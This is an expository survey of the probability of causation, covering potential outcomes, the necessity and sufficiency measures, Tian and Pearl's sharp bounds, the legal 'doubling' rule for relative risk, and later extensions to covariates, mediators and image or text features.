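# Probability of causation, from yes-or-no data to images and text

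## The question: what caused an outcome that has already happened

The probability of causation is the chance that an outcome which has occurred would not have occurred without a suspected cause. Epidemiologists want to know it when a child who grew up under nuclear fallout dies of leukaemia, and courts want to know it when a patient sues the maker of a drug. Most experiments instead estimate the average effect of a treatment on a group. John Stuart Mill recognised the difference in 1843, as Dawid and Musio (2021) recall in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. Statisticians now use "effects of causes" for questions about what a treatment does, and "causes of effects" for questions about what brought about a result that has already happened. Research on causes of effects is also called causal attribution or retrospective causal inference, and it extends well beyond medicine. *Sharp bounds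 for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) opens with an industrial reactor that shuts down after both a cooling fault and an abnormal feed, where the question is whether repairing the cooling valve would have prevented that shutdown.

Suppose Ann has a headache, takes aspirin, and recovers. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) compares two questions she might ask: "will aspirin help?" beforehand and "did the aspirin help?" afterwards. Beforehand, Ann can look up a trial on people like her, compare the recovery rates with and without aspirin, and choose. She is uncertain about an event that has yet to happen, and the trial's frequencies bear directly on it. Afterwards, she knows that she took the aspirin and that she recovered, but not whether her recovery depended on the aspirin.

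Asking what caused an outcome differs from ordinary reasoning backwards from evidence. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes, and Dawid and Musio use one such case to illustrate the difference. Given that a woman has diabetes, Bayes's theorem yields the probability that she had taken Lipitor. This is not the probability that Lipitor caused her diabetes, since she may have taken the drug and developed diabetes for some other reason, although people have often described such calculations as finding the "probabilities of causes". The court also distinguished whether Lipitor can cause diabetes from whether it had done so in the individual cases before it, and on the individual cases it found for Pfizer.

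### Potential outcomes and response types

To describe what would have happened to Ann's headache without the aspirin, statisticians use potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have if someone set the cause to a given value, so Ann has two, one with aspirin and one without. In the notation used here, x and x' mean that the cause is present or absent, y and y' mean that the outcome is present or absent, and P(y_x) is the probability of y if everyone received x. Because Ann took the aspirin, we can observe her outcome under x but never her outcome under x'.

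A person's response type is the full list of their potential outcomes. With one yes-or-no cause and one yes-or-no outcome, there are four types: helped, harmed, always and never. Epidemiologists use different names because the outcome they have in mind is usually a disease. According to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Greenland and Robins described the types in 1986 as susceptible-causative, susceptible-preventive, doomed and immune.

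Suppose a randomised trial of a headache drug finds that 60% of people recover with the drug and 40% recover without it, and that the trial is so large and well run that these figures are exact. At least two quite different populations could have produced them.

| Response type | With the drug | Without the drug | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | does not recover | 20% | 60% |
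| Harmed | does not recover | recovers | 0% | 40% |
| Always | recovers | recovers | 40% | 0% |
| Never | does not recover | does not recover | 40% | 0% |

In population A, the drug helps 20% of people and another 40% recover with or without it, so 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it. In population B, the drug helps 60% of people, who recover only with it, and harms the other 40%, who recover only without it, so the recovery rates are the same.

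Some researchers take potential outcomes as their starting point. Others compute them from a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise. Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), illustrates the computation with a bet. A gambler calls heads or tails on a fair coin and wins a dollar for a correct call, so the equation for winning is "the call matches the coin". Without seeing the coin, the gambler calls heads and wins. Pearl uses three steps to work out whether tails would also have won. First, he uses the evidence to update the noise, which here is the coin flip. Because the gambler called heads and won, the coin must have landed heads. Second, he replaces the equation for the call with the constant "tails" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Third, he solves for the payoff, which is now a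 loss, so calling heads was necessary for the win with probability 1.

### When a comparison of groups measures an effect

The trial's two recovery rates equal P(y_x) and P(y_x') because the trial assigned the drug at random. Outside trials, patients and doctors decide who gets it, which allows confounding. Confounding occurs when the suspected cause and the outcome share a common cause, which makes their association differ from the causal effect. If a doctor gives one of two equally good treatments to the sicker patients, that treatment will look worse. *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the bias as the difference between two recovery rates without treatment: the rate that the treated people would have had and the rate that the untreated people did have. Nobody can observe the first rate,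 which is why confounding is hard to rule out from observational data alone.

Exogeneity, the absence of confounding, means that the outcome rate observed under each value of the cause equals the rate if everyone received that value, so P(y|x) = P(y_x) and P(y|x') = P(y_x'). This holds when a coin toss assigns the drug. Whether a similar assumption holds for a single case can depend on who is judging. An onlooker who sees Ann reach for the aspirin may infer that her headache is bad, and so think she is less likely to recover with or without the pill. Ann already knew how bad it was, so Dawid and colleagues accept an assumption of no confounding for her but would hesitate to accept it for the onlooker.

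Researchers who cannot randomise often adjust instead, by comparing treated and untreated people who are similar in, for example, age or disease severity. Adjustment requires positivity, also called overlap, which means that every value of the cause must have a positive probability at every level of the variables adjusted for. If no one over eighty took the drug, there are no treated people in that age group to compare with the untreated. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in someone born without a uterus, from those that could occur but are by chance rare or missing in the data. Collecting more data may help with the second kind, but not the first.

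### Necessity, sufficiency, and both

"Did x cause y?" is ambiguous even when all the potential outcomes are known, and Pearl split it into three quantities.

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to cases where cause and outcome both occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause:

PN = P(y'_x' | x, y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to cases where neither occurred. It is the probability that imposing the cause would have produced the outcome:

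PS = P(y_x | x', y')

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) applies to everyone. It is the probability that a unit would have the outcome with the cause and lack it without the cause:

PNS = P(y_x, y'_x')

PN is the quantity that Ann and a plaintiff need, and recent work such as *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) still defines it this way. PS suits a health official who wants to know how an exposure would affect people who are still healthy and unexposed. PNS is the share of the population who are helped. The three satisfy PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x', y')·PS, because anyone who would have the outcome with the cause but not without it must have either both or neither.

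PN can be 0 when PS is 1. In another of Pearl's examples, a court orders an execution with probability one half. If it does, the captain signals, two riflemen who never miss both fire, and the prisoner dies. Rifleman A's shot was not necessary, since the other bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway, so PN is 0. But if there had been no order, a shot from A alone would have killed him, so PS is 1. The example also involves confounding, because the captain's signal is a common cause of A's shot and the prisoner's death. Let y now stand for death. Whenever A is seen to hold fire, the prisoner lives, so P(y|x') = 0. If someone had forced A to hold fire whatever the order, the prisoner would still have died half the time, so P(y_x') = 1/2.

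"Without the cause" needs a stated alternative. If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or paracetamol, and each alternative gives a different question. PN also does not divide blame, because an outcome can have more than one cause. A smoker who lived for years beside a busy road and developed lung cancer may have a high PN for the smoking and another for the polluted air, and Dawid and colleagues see nothing wrong if such probabilities add up to more than 1.

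Suppose Ann took the headache drug and recovered, and that she is otherwise typical of the population the trial sampled. People who took the drug and recovered are either "helped" or "always". In population A, 20 of every hundred people treated are helped and 40 are always, so PN is 20/60, or one third, and PNS is 0.2. In population B, everyone who took the drug and recovered is helped, so PN is 1 and PNS is 0.6. PS happens to equal PN in both populations because the trial's figures are symmetrical. In population A the drug never hurts anybody, and Ann probably would have recovered anyway. In population B it certainly cured her, but it also prevents recovery in the 40% of people who would have recovered without it.

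Mixtures of the two populations also fit the trial. An equal mixture has 40% helped, 20% harmed, 20% who always recover and 20% who never do, so its PNS is 0.4 and its PN is two thirds. Varying the mixture produces every PNS from 0.2 to 0.6 and every PN from one third to 1. No other values fit the trial. The helped cannot exceed the 60% who recover with the drug, and they must be at least 20% of the population because they exceed the harmed by exactly 20 points.

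So even a perfect experiment does not settle whether the drug cured Ann. More patients would not help, because each patient reveals only one potential outcome, and PN depends on how the two are related in the same person. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022), in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, give the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. The probability that it helped a healthy, treated child may be anything from one half to 1. In special cases, the trial data are enough to determine PN exactly. If nobody ever recovered without the drug, the drug would have caused every treated recovery and PN would be 1. Otherwise, determining PN requires an assumption from outside the trial. Monotonicity, the assumption that the drug never prevents recovery in anyone, would select population A. Some statisticians doubt that there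 is a definite fact about the missing outcome for such assumptions to identify.

Pearl's coin is the extreme case. A bookie could ignore the call and pay whenever the coin lands heads. Calls of heads and calls of tails would each win half the time, just as under the honest rule, so no experiment that records only calls and payoffs could tell the two rules apart. Yet PN is 1 under the honest rule and 0 under the bookie's. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) warns that effects and attribution can yield contrasting conclusions. Here, calling heads has no average effect, but every win under the honest rule was caused by the call. Geng and colleagues explain that PN is itself an average effect, taken only over people who had both the cause and the outcome. Randomisation does not reveal what would have happened to that group without the cause.

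### Two things called reverse causal inference

Ann's question is about a single case and one suspected cause. The phrase "reverse causal inference" also covers searching for unknown causes. In 2013, Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens wrote about "why" questions that name no cause in advance. For example, a hospital manager might ask why one ward's patients recover faster than another's. Gelman and Imbens treat such questions as a way to generate and test hypotheses. The manager notices a pattern that the current explanation does not cover, proposes a factor that might account for it, such as night staffing, and then uses ordinary forward causal inference to test whether that factor has an effect.

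Dawid, Humphreys and Musio class this as a collection of questions about effects of causes, because the target quantity does not condition on the treatment and outcome that actually occurred. A search for factors with average effects would pick out the headache drug, which raises recovery by 20 points, but Ann's PN could still be anywhere between one third and 1. It would also discard the gambler's call, which has no average effect on winning.

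Machine-learning researchers have tended not to separate the two. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, cite Gelman and Imbens's work as one of many attempts to find "causes of effects" by proposing and testing hypotheses. Wang and Jordan then aim to search for unknown causes, as Gelman and Imbens do, but to rank the candidates by probabilities of causation.

### Why images and text are harder

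In Ann's case there was one candidate cause, and everyone agreed on what it was. Now suppose a person labeled a photograph "dog", and we want to know what in the photograph caused the label. The raw data are pixel values, and no single pixel is a plausible cause. The candidates are features, which are functions of the whole image, such as whether it shows a dog's face or whether it shows grass. Whether two particular pixels are both nearly black is also a feature, as are countless others that no one would think to name. Someone has to choose which feature to consider, and then say what the photograph would have looked like without it.

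Features also occur together, as when most of the dogs in a collection stand on lawns. Grass then predicts the label "dog" well, but adding grass to a picture of a teapot would not make anyone call it a dog. Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning that it is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. Wang and Jordan express the difference through PS, which is high for the dog's face and low for the grass. In their setting, annotators see only the image, so the image as a whole and its label need not be confounded. The hidden common cause is whatever led the photograph to contain both a dog and a lawn. Separating the two features requires photographs of dogs without grass and of grass without dogs, and positivity fails if such combinations never appear.

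Words add a further difficulty because their effects depend on the surrounding text. For example, "not" makes a phrase negative before "good" but mildly positive before "bad". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) therefore defines the PN and PS of a word for a given surrounding text, and simulates the word's absence by having a language model replace it with something else. The paper counts a word as non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context, but concedes that this standard may be too strict, since context can arguably change the effect of any feature, which would make every feature spurious.

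## From relative risk to sharp bounds, 1989 to 2000

Long before anyone asked what in a photograph had caused its label, epidemiologists and judges wanted a number for PN. Their data were simpler: people were exposed or unexposed, and ill or well. They took the number from the relative risk (RR), the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The excess risk ratio (ERR) is the share of the exposed group's rate that lies above the unexposed group's rate:

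ERR = [P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y|x) = 1 − 1/RR

Epidemiologists often call the ERR the attributable fraction, and many have read it as the probability that the exposure caused a particular exposed patient's disease. Pearl computes it for children in southern Utah during the nuclear tests in Nevada. Of 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout, 30 died of leukaemia, compared with 16 of 59,026 children with low exposure. The relative risk is 1.6, so the ERR is about 0.375.

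In a US civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The Federal Judicial Center, the US federal courts' research and education agency, explained in its 1994 *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* how judges had tied that standard to the relative risk. At a relative risk of 2, the agent is responsible for as many cases among exposed people as all other causes combined, so there is a 50% chance that it caused any one of those cases. Above 2, the agent is more likely than not to be the cause. A federal court reasoned this way in 1982 in *Cook v. United States*, in which the plaintiff had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes the decision. Other judges accepted the rule in cases about Agent Orange and the drug Bendectin, but in 1992 an appeals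 court allowed that a relative risk below 2 might be enough in an asbestos case.

The Center warned that epidemiologists can find out whether an agent causes a disease, but whether it caused one plaintiff's disease is a legal question. A plaintiff's dose or family history may raise or lower the probability. If the Utah figures were the only evidence, a bereaved family would lose under the rule, because the relative risk of 1.6 is less than 2.

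### What an excess of cases leaves open

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a weapons test. In the example, 24 of them develop leukaemia over the next 20 years, and 18 would have done so without the exposure. The excess is six cases, so the attributable fraction is 6/24, or 0.25.

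At least two biological explanations fit these figures. The radiation may have caused mutations in six people and had no effect on the others, in which case it contributed to a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every leukaemia forward by five years, so that six cases due after the 20-year mark arrived before it and the other 18 arrived early too. It would then have contributed to all of the cases. Greenland and Robins call the six "excess cases" and use "etiologic cases" for all cases that the exposure helped to cause. Even with a perfect comparison group and a larger study, researchers can learn only the number of excess cases. Under a law that pays full compensation when the probability of causation exceeds 50%, every patient would be entitled to payment if the second explanation were true, and none would be if the first were.

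The warning had little effect on practice. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, writes that equating the two quantities without qualification was one of the most common errors made by expert witnesses and had by then entered judicial precedents and legislation.

Pearl sets timing aside by defining PN for an outcome that either occurs or doesn't within a stated period, so only excess cases count. Even then the ERR may be too low, because an exposure that causes some cases may prevent others. In *The probability of causation under a stochastic model for individual risk* (1989), Robins and Greenland pointed out that fallout might conceivably benefit a few people, since doctors treat cancer with radiation. Suppose the weapons test prevented four of the 18 leukaemias that would otherwise have occurred. Then only 14 of the 24 patients would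 have fallen ill anyway, the test caused the other ten cases, and PN is 10/24. If the test prevented all 18, it caused all 24, and PN is 1.

Robins and Greenland therefore put an interval in place of the single figure. When there is no confounding,

max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y'|x')] / P(y|x)

The lower bound on PN is the ERR, or zero if the exposed group has the lower rate. The upper bound is 1 whenever the two disease rates add up to no more than 1, as they do for any rare disease. PN lies between 0.375 and 1 for the Utah children, and between one third and 1 for the headache drug that raised recovery from 40% to 60%.

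Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half, but a relative risk of 1.6 does not guarantee a PN of one half or less. A judge who dismisses a claim because the relative risk is 1.6 has assumed that the exposure protected nobody. Jin Tian and Pearl therefore call the doubling rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not" in *Probabilities of causation: Bounds and identification* (2000).

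Tian and Pearl also answer an objection from the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark, who doubted that population figures could settle an individual claim, since no study covers everything particular to the plaintiff. Freedman and Stark implied that the right probability is the one for people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that if a court matched on every relevant detail, PN would always be 0 or 1. In their view, a standard phrased in terms of probability requires the court to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. PN at least accounts for the plaintiff's exposure and injury, unlike an average effect over the whole population.

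### Two aspects of causation

Robins and Greenland took potential outcomes as given. Pearl's 1999 paper derives them from a structural causal model, so that "y would occur with x and would not occur without it" has a definite probability even though nobody can observe both halves. For the Utah children he uses one equation:

death from leukaemia = (exposure and susceptibility) or other causes

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that no other cause was at work in an exposed child who died. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an unexposed child who survived was susceptible. If there is no confounding, PN is about 37.5% and PS is about 1.6 in ten thousand, so fallout was a fairly likely explanation of a death that had happened but very unlikely to kill any given healthy child.

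PS and PN also respond to different changes. If a new treatment saved a random half of the children who would otherwise die of leukaemia, PS would fall by about half. PN would not change, because the treatment evidently failed in any child who died. If instead a new carcinogen, unrelated to the fallout, appeared in Utah, PN would fall, because an exposed child's death would have one more possible explanation. PS would not change, because an unexposed child who survived evidently escaped the new carcinogen's effects. Pearl proves both results in general for inhibitors and alternative causes that act independently of everything else in the model.

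Susceptibility and the other causes need not be independent. A child who is sensitive to fallout may well also be sensitive to natural radiation. Pearl shows that the formula for PS requires only that exposure be unrelated to the pair, although the philosopher Clark Glymour had assumed the two were independent when he derived it.

People seem to consider both necessity and sufficiency when they explain an event. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, so each has a PN of 1, yet people blame the match rather than the oxygen. Tian and Pearl trace this difference to PS. The match's PS is the probability that oxygen is present, which is nearly 1, while the oxygen's PS is the probability that someone strikes a match, which is usually small.

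PN and PS depend only on what would happen with and without the cause, so even together they ignore the route from cause to outcome. Pearl describes a lamp that lights when either of two switches is on, wired so that turning on the first switch disconnects the second. When both are on, all the current flows through the first switch, and most people would call it the cause of the light. But PN and PS treat the two switches identically, because the lamp would stay lit if either were off, and either alone would light it.

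### Eight unknown proportions

Pearl's 1999 results covered unconfounded exposures, and covered confounded ones only under monotonicity. Tian and Pearl derived bounds on PN, PS and PNS for any combination of trial and observational data, and proved that these bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

They first sort people into eight groups by response type and actual exposure. Each group has a three-digit label showing whether y would occur with x, whether it would occur without x, and whether the person was exposed.

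| Response type | y with x? | y without x? | Proportion exposed (x) | Proportion unexposed (x') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | yes | yes | p111 | p110 |
| Helped | yes | no | p101 | p100 |
| Harmed | no | yes | p011 | p010 |
| Never | no | no | p001 | p000 |

The terms "helped" and "harmed" make sense when x is a drug and y is recovery. When y is death, "helped" refers to the people x would kill and "harmed" to those it would save.

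The eight proportions cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Observational data add three equations. For example, exposed people who had the outcome must be either "always" or "helped":

p111 + p101 = P(x, y)

p011 + p001 = P(x, y')

p110 + p010 = P(x', y)

A trial adds two more, because everyone who would have the outcome under x contributes to P(y_x), whatever they chose for themselves, and likewise for x':

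P(y_x) = p111 + p110 + p101 + p100

P(y_x') = p111 + p110 + p011 + p010

That makes six equations for eight unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain. In terms of the table, PNS = p101 + p100, PN = p101/P(x, y) and PS = p100/P(x', y'). The identity PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x', y')·PS follows from the "helped" row.

Finding the smallest or largest possible PNS is a linear program, because it means minimising or maximising a sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. Alexander Balke's 1995 computer program solves such problems symbolically, by listing the corners of the region that the constraints define in the dual problem, and it returned the bounds as formulas. The bounds are sharp because the optimisation searches every set of proportions that fits the data.

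### The bounds by hand

The lower bound on PN needs no computer. Compare the world as it was, where the outcome rate is P(y), with a world where nobody was exposed, where the rate is P(y_x'). Unexposed people have the same outcome in both. Among exposed people, removing the exposure takes the outcome away from the "helped" and gives it to the "harmed". The difference between the two rates is therefore

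P(y) − P(y_x') = p101 − p011

Since p011 cannot be negative, p101 must be at least P(y) − P(y_x'). Dividing by P(x, y) gives

PN ≥ [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y)

For the upper bound, note that p011 is part of the group who were exposed and did not have the outcome, so it cannot exceed P(x, y'). Putting that maximum into the same equation and simplifying gives the right-hand side of

max{0, [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(y'_x') − P(x', y')] / P(x, y)}

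The argument for PS runs the other way, and compares the actual world with one where everybody was exposed. This time only the unexposed change, so P(y_x) − P(y) = p100 − p010, and

max{0, [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x', y')}

The remaining freedom consists of p011 and p010, which describe different people, so the data allow any permitted value of one alongside any permitted value of the other. The smallest possible PNS is then the smallest p101 plus the smallest p100, and the largest is the sum of the two largest values:

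PNS ≥ max{0, P(y) − P(y_x')} + max{0, P(y_x) − P(y)}

PNS ≤ min{P(x, y), P(y'_x') − P(x', y')} + min{P(x', y'), P(y_x) − P(x, y)}

These bounds require no assumptions about confounding or prevention, but they do require both observational and trial data. With observational data alone, the only limit is that PNS is at most P(x, y) + P(x', y'), and PN and PS can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A trial alone limits PNS to the range from max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x')] to min[P(y_x), P(y'_x')], but it also places no limit on PN or PS. PN concerns people who chose to take the drug and then had the outcome, and a trial does not show who those people would be. If the only people who chose to take a headache drug were those who would recover with or without it, its PN would be 0, even if the trial had found a large benefit.

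Exogeneity removes this difficulty by making those who choose the exposure comparable with those who do not. The trial rates then equal the observed rates, and the bounds become

max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y'|x')]

with the bounds on PN obtained by dividing both ends by P(y|x), and those on PS by dividing both ends by P(y'|x'). The bounds on PN are Robins and Greenland's. Pearl had derived all three sets in 1999 from a stronger form of exogeneity, which Tian and Pearl show to be unnecessary here.

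### If the cause never prevents the outcome

Monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention", empties the two "harmed" cells, so p011 = p010 = 0, and those were the only unknowns left. Each lower bound becomes an exact value:

PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x')

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y)

PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')

PN requires only the rate without exposure, and PS requires only the rate with it. These rates can come from a trial or from adjusting observational data for common causes. In Utah, terrain and altitude might affect how much fallout and how much cosmic radiation a child received. Pearl computes the leukaemia rate among unexposed children at each level of such factors, then averages these rates over the whole population. This gives P(y_x'), the rate without exposure, if the factors include every common cause of exposure and leukaemia.

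If exogeneity also holds, PN reduces to 1 − 1/RR. So the epidemiologists' formula is correct when there is no confounding and no prevention, two assumptions that Tian and Pearl say the attribution literature rarely states. Under the same assumptions, PS reduces to [P(y|x) − P(y|x')]/[1 − P(y|x')]. Epidemiologists had called this expression the "relative difference" since 1958, and the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed it in 1997 as a measure of "causal power" in a theory of how people judge causes.

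When confounding is present, the ERR needs a correction. Splitting P(y) into its exposed and unexposed parts turns the formula for PN into

PN = ERR + [P(y|x') − P(y_x')] / P(x, y)

The numerator of the second term is the disease rate among unexposed people minus the rate the whole population would have had without exposure. It is positive when unexposed people were at higher risk to begin with. Comparing exposed people with them then makes the exposure look safer than it is, and the correction raises PN. Because P(x, y) is often tiny, a little confounding can change PN substantially. If monotonicity is in doubt, the corrected figure is still the lower bound on PN.

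### The case of Mr. A

Tian and Pearl apply the bounds to a hypothetical lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease, and died. His family sues the manufacturer, which cites a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The family replies that the trial describes all patients, whereas Mr. A chose the drug himself and died while using it. They present observational data on patients who also chose for themselves whether to take it. The manufacturer objects that such data may be badly biased, for example if terminal patients are more likely to want the relief it offers.

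| Per 1,000 patients | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Observed users | Observed non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

Users and non-users are equally numerous in the observational study. From the trial, P(y_x) = 0.016 and P(y_x') = 0.014. From the observational study, P(y) = 30/2000 = 0.015, P(x, y) = 2/2000 = 0.001 and P(x', y') = 972/2000 = 0.486. The lower bound on PN is

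(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

So the drug certainly killed Mr. A, and the calculation did not assume monotonicity. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 observed patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug. Terminal patients had avoided the drug, contrary to what the manufacturer suggested.

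Neither side could have shown this with its own evidence alone. Treating the trial's excess risk ratio (ERR) as PN would put the chance that the drug killed Mr. A at (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016, or 12.5%. In the observational data, the drug appears to save lives, with 2 deaths per thousand among users against 28 among non-users, and the ERR is −13, which cannot be a probability. Adding the confounding correction, (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, gives 1.

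Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the result is fragile. If 15 of every thousand trial patients had died without the drug, rather than 14, the lower bound on PN would drop from 1 to 0 and the upper bound would stay at 1. If 13 had died, the two studies would contradict each other, because non-users who died already make up 14 of every thousand patients in the observational study. In a trial with a thousand patients in each arm, chance alone could easily shift the count by three or four deaths. The argument also requires that both studies sample the same population. The example shows that two sources that are uninformative separately can be decisive together, but a court should not expect real data to give such a clear result.

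The same figures also bound the risk for Mr. B, who has the disease, has never taken the drug, is still alive and is deciding whether to start. His risk is PS, which lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. The death rate was 0.2% among observed users and 1.6% among trial patients who received the drug. These rates don't measure his risk, because both studies include people unlike him, and he already knows that he survived without the drug.

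The upper figure is high because the drug might have saved the non-users who died. If it would have saved all of them, it would have to kill more of the non-users who survived to produce the 16 deaths per thousand recorded in the trial. If the drug never prevents death, Mr. B's risk is 0.2%. Tian and Pearl note that this risk could be measured directly by giving the drug to a random sample of non-users. Using past data instead requires assuming that his susceptibility has not changed. That assumption is reasonable for a patient's physiology but poor for an economy subject to constant shocks.

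### A test for prevention

Monotonicity is an assumption about pairs of potential outcomes that nobody observes together, yet data can refute it. With the "harmed" cells empty, P(y) − P(y_x') equals p101 and P(y_x) − P(y) equals p100. Neither can be negative, so

P(y_x) ≥ P(y) ≥ P(y_x')

If exposure never prevents the outcome, the outcome rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate if everyone were exposed and the rate if no one were. Mr. A's data meet this condition, with 16 deaths per thousand if everyone took the drug, 15 when people chose, and 14 if no one took it. Had the trial instead recorded 18 deaths per thousand with the drug and 16 without it, the drug would still have looked harmful on average, but the observed rate of 15 would have been below both. Taking the drug away from the people who chose it would then have increased deaths, so it must have been keeping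 some of them alive.

The test can also fail because the trial recruited from a different population than the observational study. A researcher who is sure on biological grounds that the exposure cannot protect anyone can therefore use the inequalities to check whether the two samples come from the same population.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the "harmed" may exist but be fewer than the "helped" in each group. Under exogeneity the test is weaker still, because P(y) is then an average of the other two rates and falls between them whenever the exposure raises the outcome rate. A drug that harms 40% of people and helps 60% would pass. No other test on the same data could do better, because any data that pass this one and satisfy the inequalities that hold with or without monotonicity could have come from a model in which the cause never prevents the outcome.

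### A number, an interval or nothing

What can be learned about PN depends on the two assumptions and on the data at hand, as Tian and Pearl set out:

| Assumptions | Trial only | Observational data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | ERR | ERR | ERR |
| Exogeneity only | interval | interval | interval |
| Monotonicity only | nothing | nothing | ERR plus correction |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | interval |

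"Nothing" means that every value from 0 to 1 remains possible. Monotonicity alone does not help a plaintiff who has only one kind of study, because an observational study may be confounded and a trial does not show who would have chosen the exposure. Exogeneity alone always gives an interval, which for a rare disease runs from the ERR to 1.

PNS requires less information because it describes the whole population and does not depend on who chose the treatment. A randomized trial alone bounds PNS within an interval. If monotonicity also holds, PNS equals the difference between the outcome rates in the trial's two arms.

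## More causes, more values and narrower bounds, 2000 to 2026

Tian and Pearl had proved that nobody can narrow their intervals without more data or more assumptions. Many later researchers added data on a third variable. Kuroki and Cai in 2011, Dawid, Musio and Murtas in 2017, and Mueller, Li and Pearl in 2022 used covariates, which are characteristics such as age that the exposure does not affect. They divided the population into groups by covariate, bounded the probability of causation within each group, and averaged the bounds.

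Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example of a randomised trial with two strata, which might be younger and older people:

| | Share of population | Outcome rate with treatment | Outcome rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Older | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 25% | 45% |

In the whole population, the treatment makes the outcome less common, so the bounds on PN are 0 and 1. But among younger people it raises the rate by 30 points, so it must cause the outcome in at least 30% of them, or 15% of the whole population. Since 25% of treated people have the outcome, PN is at least 15/25, or 0.6. The pooled relative risk is 5/9, so a judge who applied the doubling rule to it would dismiss a claim that is more likely true than not.

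The figure of 0.6 applies to a treated person who had the outcome and whose age the court does not know. If the court knows that the plaintiff is young, PN is at least 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the plaintiff is old, PN may be anything from 0 to 1.

Stratifying raised the lower bound because the large benefit to older people had hidden the harm to younger ones. If a treatment raises the outcome rate in every stratum, or lowers it in every stratum, the lower bound is the same with or without the covariate. Zhang and colleagues proved that the averaged bounds are sharp.

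### Variables between cause and outcome

A mediator is a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Researchers cannot simply stratify by it, because the cause changes it. Shu, Lei and Li (2026) show in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* that a mediator can still lower the upper bound on PNS, although their method leaves the lower bound unchanged.

Suppose the headache drug that raised recovery from 40% to 60% works only by relaxing a muscle. The muscle relaxes in 60% of people with the drug and 20% without it. Recovery follows in 80% of people whose muscle relaxes and 30% of those whose muscle stays tense. The drug can help only people whose muscle it changes. At most 60% of people would relax only with the drug, and at most 70% of those would recover only when relaxed, because 30% of people recover when tense. The drug can therefore help at most 42% of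 people by relaxing the muscle. It might also tense the muscle in up to 20% of people, of whom up to 20% might recover only when tense, which adds 4%. So the drug helps at most 46% of people, rather than 60%, and the upper bound on PN falls from 1 to 0.46/0.6, or about 0.77. This calculation requires that nothing else affects both the muscle and recovery.

Researchers rarely know the full causal diagram, and the information they have may come from different studies. One study might report results by age and another by sex, with no figures for age and sex together. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, add each available figure as a constraint to the kind of linear program that Tian and Pearl used. To use a covariate, the researcher needs to know only that the exposure does not affect it.

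In simulations of 1,000 populations with six covariates, the average width of the interval for PNS was 0.397 using no covariates, 0.325 using the best single covariate and 0.317 using all six. The best covariate alone thus gave nearly all the narrowing. In another 1,000 populations with one confounder and one mediator, the average width fell from 0.283 to 0.242 using the confounder and to 0.231 using both.

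Mediators also make the computation harder, because their constraints include products of unknowns. Xie and Li acknowledge that a solver may then stop at a local optimum. If it misses the true maximum, the resulting interval is too narrow and may exclude the true value.

### Causes and outcomes with many values

Ann might take zero, one or two tablets, and her headache might vanish, ease or persist. A response type specifies the outcome under each treatment, so if the cause and the outcome each have n values, there are n^n types. Tian and Pearl's linear program needs an unknown for each combination of type and treatment received, which makes 81 unknowns for three values, 1,024 for four and 100 billion for ten.

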